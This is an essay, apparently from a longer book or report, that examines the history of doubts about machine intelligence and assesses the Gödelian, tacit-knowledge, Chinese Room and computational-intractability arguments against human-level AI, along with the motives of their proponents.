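The salesmen's line is ambiguous in a similar way. A computer does carry out its program, but its programmers may not know what it will do. One checkers program, for example, improved with practice and beat human players. The line was also more than a century old. Ada Lovelace had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing had replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, partly because he did his calculations hurriedly and carelessly.

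IT Jungle claims that the slogan became an "article of faith" for the next fifty years. A similar claim did appear in the business press. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a researcher could not make a machine do anything original until he had "painstakingly instructed it how to be original". Burck may have got this idea from IBM, from the long tradition behind the slogan or from looking at the programs of the day. If customers did learn it from salesmen, they could have believed it sincerely whatever the salesmen thought.

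There is good evidence that IBM reduced its support for AI, and second-hand but plausible evidence that it changed its message to calm customers. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone at IBM stopped believing in machine intelligence.

### The quarrel over Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for RAND in 1965. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had taken some early successes as proof that they would soon make gold. He argued that human thinking depends on abilities that nobody can reduce to rules. Armer had brought Dreyfus to RAND. By McCorduck's account, Armer had expected an impartial critic and was dismayed by the paper. He held it back for a time, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold it.

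Armer's delay is one of the few documented cases in this history where someone's wishes affected how they treated an argument, and Armer was a supporter of AI. He also noticed what he was doing and stopped.

In 1968 Seymour Papert, one of the leaders of MIT's AI research, replied with a memo called "The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies". The title is insulting, but Papert was accusing Dreyfus of plain error. For instance, he mocked an argument that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Readers can check a complaint like that without knowing anything about Dreyfus's character.

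Dreyfus had reported in 1965 that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the early chess programs. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers joked that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that a computer could not play good chess. If so, his critics had refuted an impossibility claim he never made. The game did show that programs were improving quickly, which weakened his claim that the field was stuck. But beating an amateur fell far short of Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

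Dreyfus himself supplied the best evidence of a motive on his side. In a 2007 paper on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and AI, he recalled that students from MIT's AI laboratory used to come to his classes in the early 1960s and tell him, in effect, that philosophers had failed to understand the mind in two thousand years and that the laboratory had now taken over. A philosopher might well want to prove such students wrong. But Dreyfus already held the views about rules and human understanding from which his criticism followed. He probably both wanted the students to be wrong and expected them to be, and we cannot tell from his recollection how much each influenced his criticism.

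The AI researchers behaved more like Russell's tribe than Dreyfus did. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, confirmed this and said he had deliberately eaten with Dreyfus in public because he thought the others were being childish. Weizenbaum rejected Dreyfus's position at the time, so he had no reason to make him look like a victim. His testimony shows that the group united against a critic, but it does not show whether Papert's objections were correct.

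### Lighthill on the builders

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to write. He judged that attempts to build general-purpose robots had been a disappointment, and he suggested a motive for why people kept trying. Some had argued, he wrote, that men do laborious creative work to make up for being unable to bear children. If so, building robots would be the ideal compensation. His evidence was that robots seemed to live in a child's world of games, puzzles and stacking blocks.

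Lighthill called the suggestion "highly uncharitable", and his main case did not depend on it. He argued that results had fallen short of promises, and that the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively as problems get larger. Still, like Turing, he guessed at a deep wish that might explain why people held the view opposite to his own, and neither man asked the people concerned.

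In his draft, Samuel gave a more mundane explanation for the games. Researchers chose "toy" problems because these required new principles but were defined well enough for people to measure their progress. His own checkers program began in the late 1940s at the University of Illinois, which had $110,000 for a computer and needed more. His group planned to build a small machine quickly and do something spectacular with it, so that the trustees would pay for a better one. A championship checkers match was due in a neighbouring town the following spring, and they meant to have the computer challenge and beat the winner, a plan Samuel looked back on as naive.

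So at least one builder made a machine play games for publicity. He may be wrong about his own unconscious motives, but Lighthill had no better evidence about them.

### Two insiders who turned

Terry Winograd became well known around 1970 for SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions to move blocks in a simulated world. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, in which they concluded that nobody can program a computer to be intelligent. Drawing heavily on the philosopher Heidegger, they argued that understanding depends on a background of shared practice that no one can spell out completely for a machine. They wanted engineers to design tools that help people communicate.

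Winograd's reversal is the clearest of these cases because he had helped build the kind of system he later criticized. It also went against his most obvious interest, since his reputation rested on SHRDLU and his new argument made SHRDLU look like a dead end.

But he had a different interest by then. Flores's company sold The Coordinator, a program for managing conversations at work that was based on the ideas in the book. A critic could say that Winograd and Flores were disparaging a rival approach to computing. The commercial interest may equally have followed from the argument, because people who decide that computers should support conversation have a good reason to build software that does so. Winograd had also discussed these questions with Dreyfus and Searle in the 1970s, so a purely commercial explanation would leave out the intellectual history of his change of mind.

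Weizenbaum's case is different, although people often mention the two together. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as replacing a judge or a psychiatrist, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them".

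He did think a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because it would lack a human body and upbringing. But he also wrote that he saw no way to limit the degree of intelligence a machine could reach in principle. He therefore did not make the impossibility claim in its usual form, and listing him among those who thought AI impossible is a misreading.

Weizenbaum said that he felt the dread Turing had described. He treated it as a reason for restraint and did not conclude from it that machines could not become intelligent. Restraint is also the role that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows such fears. McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book", largely for its moralizing, which was at least a complaint about claims that Weizenbaum had made.

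### Commercial, emotional and intellectual causes

Money seems to have influenced what organizations funded and what they told the public, and plausibly influenced both at IBM. Cases where it changed someone's opinion are harder to find. Samuel kept forecasting powerful machines while IBM was reassuring its customers, and Winograd's commercial interest may have resulted from his new opinion. An organization's public doubt or enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to what its researchers believe.

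Emotional explanations are the most common in these disputes and have the least evidence behind them. Turing and Lighthill based theirs on general assumptions about people. They may have been right about some people, but they did not show that any particular person's belief came from fear or envy. Weizenbaum did state his fear publicly, and his case shows that people who fear artificial intelligence do not always deny that it is possible.

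Winograd's reasons are easier to examine than the other insider's because he published an argument that others could attack, though this does not rule out a motive. Disappointment was probably another cause of such doubt. By the 1980s researchers had been promising intelligent machines for a quarter of a century, and someone who lost confidence after those promises failed was responding to evidence, even if she concluded too much from it.

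However, not everyone who was disappointed became a doubter. In 1964 Samuel had predicted that by 1984 computers would learn from experience and converse freely with their users. In 1983, aged 81, he admitted that he had "completely missed the mark". He blamed the field for neglecting machine learning rather than deciding that the goal was impossible. He attributed this neglect partly to graduate students choosing thesis topics that would earn them a degree quickly and with little work. This diagnosis suited him, since his own best work was on machine learning and he complained that others were still describing it twenty years later. But the systems that eventually learned to converse did so by machine learning, much as he had said they would have to.

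## Do the philosophical and mathematical arguments rule out machine intelligence?

Three well-known arguments against machine intelligence come from philosophy and mathematical logic. The first starts from Gödel's theorem, the second from skills that people cannot put into words, and the third from the difference between handling symbols and understanding them. None of them shows that machines cannot match or exceed people at intellectual work. Their original versions also predate the present alarm about AI by decades, so fear of its consequences is unlikely to have produced them.

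### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved this sentence, it would have proved a falsehood. So the system does not prove it, and since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true. Most of Gödel's work went into showing rigorously that this reasoning, which most people distrust at first, is sound.

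Turing saw that someone might use such results against his imitation game. An interrogator could ask the computer a question of this kind, which it would answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied briefly that people may have the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the interrogator would need detailed knowledge of the computer's program to construct the question, and the game does not provide it. The argument is therefore a weak objection to the game.

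John Lucas had a different target. He wanted to show that a mind is not the same thing as a machine, whether or not the machine could pass for one. In outline, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued:

1. A machine that does arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system. Whatever the machine can produce as true, the system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot produce as true.
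3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot. No mind is such a machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions. Lucas answered that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could program the machine to keep adding such sentences forever, but a finite rule would have to generate the list, and a mind could use that rule to find a sentence the list leaves out. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who holds that the mind is a machine, has to name one definite machine, and Lucas then looks for its Gödel sentence. Turing had remarked that nobody could triumph over all machines simultaneously. Lucas thought this irrelevant, because a mind that differs from each machine in turn is not any of them.

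The weak point is premise 3. Gödel's theorem establishes only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, someone has to know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lucas (2003) recalled in *The Gödelian Argument* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection when he first heard the argument. It has since become the standard reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail, because they require a mind that can always tell whether a system is consistent. Real logicians can't always tell. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, didn't know that his theory of sets was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell told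 him.

Lucas replied that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the way that matters. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would be ready to assert anything. People are selective, and when they notice a contradiction they try to get rid of it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that ordinary human muddle makes us inconsistent machines, but it doesn't deal with a contradiction buried so deep that nobody meets it in a lifetime. In a 1990 lecture, Lucas conceded that against this possibility his argument "can avail us nothing" (Lucas 2003, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*). He fell back on the claim that if all minds were ultimately inconsistent, nobody could argue rationally for anything, including the view that minds are machines. But mathematicians did a great deal of good work with informal ideas about sets that turned out to be contradictory,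 so a hidden flaw in someone's reasoning does not make all of it worthless.

Lucas also tried to make the mechanist supply the missing premise, that the machine is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for this, Lucas said, the machine isn't a serious candidate for a model of the mind. If he can, Lucas takes his word for it and concludes that the Gödel sentence is true. But this argument depends on what people can certify, and a brain might work exactly as a computer does even if nobody could ever establish that its program was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made roughly this point in 1967, when he argued that he might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

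Lucas thought that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him work out the Gödel sentence of a very complicated machine, but their calculations would not show whether the machine's formal system was consistent. If a mind may take the mechanist's word that it is, it is hard to see why a machine may not. A machine given that extra assumption could derive the original system's Gödel sentence as well. Lucas would call it a different machine, but a person who learns something has changed in much the same way.

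Another reply applies the argument to Lucas himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a sentence that C. H. Whiteley devised in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that their minds are of a higher kind than his.

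### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a new form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The new form does not need a mechanist to vouch for anything. Simplified from the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, which means that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
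3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But if I am F, and know it, my reasoning can go no further than F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) thought this argument had received too little attention, and he found it more novel and interesting than the other Gödelian argument in the same book. But he thought step 2 was its greatest weakness, and he tried to show in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the claim to know one's own soundness by itself leads to a contradiction.

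Another, simpler reason to doubt step 2 is that mathematicians sometimes accept faulty proofs. Replying to Penrose in McDermott (1995), *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" conclusions have to be sound. That answer works only if mathematicians can tell at the time which conclusions are unassailable, and Kempe's readers evidently could not.

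The contradiction in step 5 may not come from the assumption that the mind is a machine. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the Knower Paradox, in which two assumptions produce a contradiction without any mention of machines: that whatever I know is true, and that I can come to know an arithmetical sentence by deducing it from things I know. Schwarz thinks the Gödelian argument relies on essentially the same assumption about deduction, so we should be wary of blaming the assumption that the mind is a machine. Another reason for caution is that Penrose's argument needs "type-free" notions of truth and provability, as Koellner (2018) found in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*. These notions apply even to statements about truth and provability themselves, and self-reference of that sort is a familiar source of paradox.

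Even if Lucas or Penrose were right, the result would support the claim that no digital computer can equal a human mind only on a very strict reading of "equal". Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many things and allowed that one might be better "in nearly all respects". He called the question that such a machine could not answer niggling, even trivial. His thesis is consistent with a computer that is a better scientist, strategist and negotiator than any human being but cannot assert its own Gödel sentence, and most people would call that computer a superintelligence.

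The argument also does not exclude other kinds of artificial mind. Lucas accepted that engineers might one day create "something of silicon with a mind of its own", though by his definition it would no longer count as a machine. Penrose is a materialist who thinks the brain exploits physical processes that no computer can simulate. If so, an engineer might build a device that exploits them too. *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument"*, a recent defense, extends the idea from minds to the physical world, which it holds contains truths that no algorithm can derive. That would make it harder to explain why only brains could make use of them.

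The dates don't fit the idea that these authors were avoiding the consequences of AI. Turing was answering the mathematical objection by the late 1940s. Lucas first read his paper in Oxford in October 1959, and Penrose published his second book twenty years before Hawking, Musk and Bostrom alarmed the public in 2014. Lucas was open about what he hoped to gain. His paper ends by discussing free will and expressing relief that philosophers need no longer fear "the bogey of mechanist determinism", the idea that people are automata and not moral agents. Penrose cared about consciousness and the future of physics. The logician Solomon Feferman wrote in his review, *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, that Penrose was advancing "his deep convictions" about human thought. Lucas and Penrose each had a preferred conclusion, but neither needed AI to fail to feel safe or keep his job.

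### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't state, such as the rules a cyclist follows to keep her balance. In 1950, Turing considered an early argument along these lines, which held that people are not machines because rules describe what a machine will do, but no set of rules describes what a person should do in every circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the shift from "should" to "will". If laws of nature determine all behaviour, they determine a person's as much as a machine's, even if nobody can write those laws down.

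Hubert Dreyfus gave the argument much more substance in his 1965 paper for RAND and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Reduced to its bones, his case was:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on know-how and a sense of what is relevant, which people cannot state fully as facts and rules.
2. A computer can acquire an ability only if programmers state the relevant facts and rules.
3. So computers cannot acquire human intelligence.

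Premise 1 has held up well. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to write down common sense fact by fact. After forty years it had 25 million entries and still could not give programs the background knowledge of a human expert. Dreyfus would have expected this result, though it doesn't prove that such a list is impossible.

Premise 2 is false, though it was a fair description of most AI research when Dreyfus wrote. A neural network is a program with many numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a van from camera images paired with the correct steering. Later versions learned from a person's driving. Nobody wrote rules for staying on the road, and the driver did not have to explain what he was doing. The computer did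 follow rules, but these were arithmetic rules for adjusting the numbers and contained nothing about driving.

Machines have since learned much harder physical skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Swift, a racing drone that had learned to fly largely by trial and error in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift acquired this bodily skill without anyone putting it into words. But racing on a known course is a narrow skill, so the result is no evidence that a machine can acquire common sense.

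Dreyfus saw the importance of this change early. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart welcomed neural networks as a way to produce intelligent behaviour without an explicit theory of the world. But they doubted that a network would generalize from its examples as people do unless it shared human needs and something like a human body. This more modest position is a prediction about how networks will fail, and researchers can test it by giving networks situations unlike those in their training. Dreyfus's original argument supports the claim that particular methods will not produce human-level AI, and he was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, but it does not show that no computer ever will.

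### Denning's revival

The computer scientist Peter Denning has made tacit knowledge the basis of a stronger claim. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, blames Turing for the assumption that intelligence can exist without a body. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives the core of his case:

1. Human-level intelligence requires tacit knowledge, which includes common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.
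2. A machine can compute only with what someone or something has encoded in a physical form.
3. Tacit knowledge resists any such encoding, because people cannot articulate it and have no idea what to measure in the body to reveal it.
4. So machines cannot reach human-level intelligence.

This argument depends on premise 3, but the fact that people don't know how to write down a violinist's skill doesn't mean that nothing can encode it. ALVINN's numbers encoded enough of a driver's skill to steer a van, although neither the driver nor Pomerleau could have written them out. A learning system needs examples or practice, not a teacher who understands her own abilities. Children likewise learn to talk and catch balls from adults who could not explain how either is done.

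Denning comes close to granting this. He accepts that artificial neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own, which people will not understand. But then a machine can have know-how that nobody has articulated, and his remaining claim is that this know-how will differ from ours. That may well be true, but we can only tell whether it will be worse by testing how well the machine performs.

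His violinist example shifts from what a robot can do to what it can understand. He says that even a robot that could imitate skilled musicians could not grasp how a musician feels when she plays or how an audience feels when it listens. But a robot could lack those feelings and still play beautifully. The example supports the claim that machines will not understand what they do, but they could lack that understanding and still be very capable.

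Denning's remarks about context are harder to dismiss. He argues that every conversation rests on assumptions from earlier conversations, which rest on others, without end. Much of this context is never written down, so a system that learns only from text will miss some of it. But people also manage without an endless chain of contexts, using only the part that a finite brain has retained. Language models can often recognize sarcasm, one of Denning's examples of what context reveals, though no programmer gave them rules for it. How much further they can go depends on data, bodies and training, and an argument about encoding cannot settle it in advance.

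If Denning's argument were sound, it would show that no digital computer, and perhaps no machine without a living body, could have human-level intelligence. The publisher's description of the book is less consistent. It says that machines can never have tacit knowledge, but also that those who seek AGI "have a long wait ahead", which is a much weaker prediction than that AGI will never arrive.

### When did Denning begin to doubt?

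Unlike Lucas, Denning published his impossibility claim when the consequences of AI looked close, so the history of his opinion matters more. That history begins well before the book, with his 1990 *American Scientist* column "Is Thinking Computable?", which presented Penrose's first book as a serious challenge to the idea that thought is computation. In 2019 he and Ted Lewis published "Intelligence May Not Be Computable" in the same magazine.

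Denning's later essays appeared in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, whose page *Peter J. Denning* lists his articles with one-sentence summaries. "The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence" argued that it is hard to team people with machines because machines cannot read the context of use. It came out in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, so he and his co-author must have written it before the public excitement began. In 2023, one essay asked whether people can trust generative AI, and another, "The Smallness of Large Language Models", argued that language and human beings contain far more than large language models can master.

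The record shows that he did not come to this view suddenly. His wording did become stronger, from "may not be computable" in 2019 to the later claim that there is knowledge machines can never have. A critic could attribute this to growing alarm, but a writer may also become surer of an argument after spending years on it, and publishers like bold claims.

Denning expects networks of AI agents that fall short of human intelligence to cause severe problems, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. "We do not yet know how to live safely with these machines," he writes. A wish to avoid troubling consequences is therefore a poor explanation for his claim of impossibility, at least where safety is concerned.

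A wish to protect human identity fits Denning better. He wants readers to "reassert our humanity" and celebrate what makes people different from machines, and the description of his book presents "renouncing the idea that we are a form of machine" as a way to escape machines' control. Someone who places such hope in a difference between people and machines has a reason to want it to be permanent. But Denning could have first concluded that the difference was permanent and then begun to celebrate it, and his earlier articles make that order at least as likely.

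### The Chinese Room

John Searle published his argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes in the book and passes out the shapes it prescribes. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, yet he understands nothing. A computer running a program, he argued, is in the same position. He later put the reasoning into explicit steps, roughly as follows:

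1. A program handles symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning: they are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Premise 3 is the most open to question. The best-known reply is that Searle, the man in the room, is only one part of a system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but he, the rule book and the symbols together might. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

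This is less decisive than it sounds. If someone asked the memorizing man in Chinese about his childhood, the answer would come from the rules. It might describe a childhood in Shanghai that he never had, and he would not know what he had said. There would then be some reason to speak of two sets of thoughts in one head, and the man's ignorance of Chinese would not tell us what the other set contained. The reply shows that asking the man cannot settle whether anything in the room understands, but it does not show that anything does. Premise 3 remains an intuition that many people share and others don't, and philosophers have not agreed on a theory of meaning that would settle it.

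The dispute hardly matters to whether machines can match people, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Like Block's Blockhead, the room supports at most the claim that machines may act intelligently without understanding. Searle's argument also doesn't rule out every artificial mind. He thought that brains are machines that think, and that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He objected to the idea that a program alone could supply those powers.

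In 1980 few people feared superintelligence, and Searle was attacking a theory about the mind that some AI researchers and philosophers held. He used the argument to reassure people much later, in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*. There he maintained that computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives, so we need not fear that they will decide to destroy us. But a chess program can still win without any desire to win in Searle's sense. A machine that selects actions by how well they serve a goal could do harm whether or not it understands the goal.

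Searle had believed the premise for 34 years, so the 2014 alarm about AI cannot explain why he held it. It might explain why he did not examine the step from "no real motives" to "no danger" more closely. But he may equally have thought the step obvious, as people often do when applying a favourite argument to a new topic.

### Soundness and motive

We can learn little about an author's motives from whether their argument is sound. A desire to believe in free will might have kept Lucas working until he found a valid proof, and Kempe's error in his proof of the four-colour theorem can be explained without reference to what he wished were true.

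The age of an argument is evidence about its author's motives, not about the motives of people who use it later. Lucas was not worried about losing his job to AI in 1959, but a translator who uses his argument today may be.

An author's response after someone has found the weak point is more informative. Lucas's record is mixed. When he admitted that his argument did not work against a deeply hidden inconsistency, he kept the conclusion and turned to another argument, as a motivated reasoner would. But he made the admission himself, in public, and he remarked that his critics' anger did not prove him right. Dreyfus changed his claim when neural networks made the old one untenable, though he remained doubtful.

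Gödel offers the most useful comparison, because he shared Lucas's conviction but did not claim to have proved it. Lucas describes him as a convinced dualist who thought it obvious that minds differ from matter. Yet in a lecture on 26 December 1951, Gödel claimed only that his theorem shows that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable mathematical problems of a certain kind. He believed the former for a philosophical reason, which was that human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recognized that his theorem is also compatible with the mind's being a machine.

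## Do the arguments from computation and engineering rule it out?

Unlike Gödel, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-level AI by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. Their proof depends on an assumption about those examples that they do not justify. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that people are too complex for anyone to model mathematically, but an engineer may not need a model of a person to build a capable machine. The more modest claim that language models alone will not reach human level remains open, although machines have done well on some tests of the kind that doubters expected them to fail.

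### The problem that van Rooij and colleagues pose

Van Rooij and colleagues call their problem AI-by-Learning. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, draws examples from a distribution, which fixes how often each possible example turns up. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The researchers write both as strings of ones and zeros and measure a situation's complexity by the length of its string, n.

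From these examples the engineer has to produce a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. In symbols, a program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all available behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a program choosing at random would act like a person 1 percent of the time. The margin over chance, ε(n), can be tiny, but it must not shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. For n = 100, a margin of 1/n² is one in ten thousand, so a program that acted like a person 1.01 percent of the time would pass. The low bar is deliberate, because if the easy version is infeasible, the real task must be too.

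A problem is intractable when the number of steps needed to solve it grows too quickly with the problem's size, n. Suppose one method needs n³ steps and another needs 2ⁿ. At n = 10, the two are close, at 1,000 and 1,024 steps. At n = 100, a computer that takes a billion steps per second finishes the first method in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. Theorists count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

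"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which people have failed to find one. Most specialists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the argument against a fast method for AI-by-Learning depends on that assumption.

### How the proof works

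The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In that problem, a source produces strings of n digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which, and no fast method can do so reliably, even though the two cases are very different.

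The reduction runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give the examples to the method.
3. Test the program that the method returns on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
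5. This procedure is fast and almost always right. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so the supposed method cannot exist.

Step 4 gives the right answer because the method, if it works at all, will find a program that does better than chance whenever one exists, and it can't find one when none exists.

The labels in step 2 don't have to be related to human behaviour. The reduction only works if the method can learn from any source from which a fast process can draw examples. Given the standard assumption, the proof shows that no fast method can learn from all such sources, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is a source that every fast method fails to learn from. The theorem also concerns how the work grows, so an engineer can't use it alone to determine whether the situations people actually face are already too complex.

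### Guerzhoy's objection

Within weeks, Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, pointed out this gap in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He notes that the original paper uses the letter D for human behaviour when describing the problem and for an arbitrary source when proving the theorem. He accepts that the proof can work for arbitrary sources, but theorists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn from examples.

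A computer can scramble a message with a cryptographic hash function in an instant, but nobody knows how to learn the function by looking at scrambled messages. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players make legal moves, and the photographs people look at contain edges and objects, not random dots. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, but proving that would require a mathematical description of it, which nobody has.

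Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Every step stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. The proof would then imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs even slightly better than chance, but a neural network learned to label them well in 2012. The same reasoning would also make it infeasible to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

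The best defence available to van Rooij and her colleagues is that they consider only sources of data that a fast process could imitate. This restriction fits their assumption that human thinking is itself a computation, and van Rooij had suggested on social media that the restriction matters. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little, since a fast process can also produce scrambled messages and strings that no person would ever write.

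Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including the ones that scramble. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads. Learning may become much easier, he adds, if the examples include the written working, and the task becomes unnatural if they leave it out. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret key, so failing at this would not make a machine less capable than we are.

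A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No learner does well on every source of data, but one whose preferences match the source can learn it quickly. This is why networks that look for the same small features all over an image learn well from photographs. Engineers may never find the right preferences for human behaviour, but nobody has proved that they can't.

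Van Rooij still holds her conclusion. In 2026 she and her co-author Olivia Guest warned psychologists about using AI in research and again described AI systems as decoys. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, quoted her as saying that researchers "can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code". That may be sensible advice, but it does not address Guerzhoy's criticism.

Even a sound version of the proof would not rule out machines that outperform people. AI-by-Learning requires behaviour like ours, but a chess program that beats every human player often makes moves that no human would choose, and its play becomes less like ours as it improves. The paper treats "human-like" and "human-level" almost as one goal, but its formula covers only the first.

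They have a fair point against people who call AGI inevitable. Anyone who says that engineers are bound to succeed should give a reason to think those engineers have a workable method, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But this doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues openly complain that big technology companies dominate the story people tell about AI, and they hope to reclaim AI as a tool for building theories of the mind. They therefore had some reason to welcome the theorem, and perhaps to check less carefully the step from human behaviour to arbitrary sources. But the journal that published the proof, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, also missed the problem, and in 2026 it published Guerzhoy's objection. An ordinary mistake is enough to explain the flaw. Because the proof was formal, Guerzhoy could find the flaw without guessing at anyone's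 motives.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a broader problem for arguments from intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced beings who talk. If no physical process can feasibly produce such beings, either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks doubting the assumption is more reasonable.

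The example of evolution is suggestive but not decisive against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not have to copy an existing species from examples. But engineers don't have to do that either, since they can reward a machine for winning games or proving theorems and let it find its own method.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the lack of a model to compute with, not from how much computing would be needed. They made their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it against critics in October 2026.

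They distinguish systems that explicit equations can capture from complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their surroundings, never reach equilibrium and have no fixed set of possible states. People and the societies they live in are complex systems in this sense. In a conversation, for instance, each remark can change the context and what the speakers intend, so the next exchange may follow no earlier pattern.

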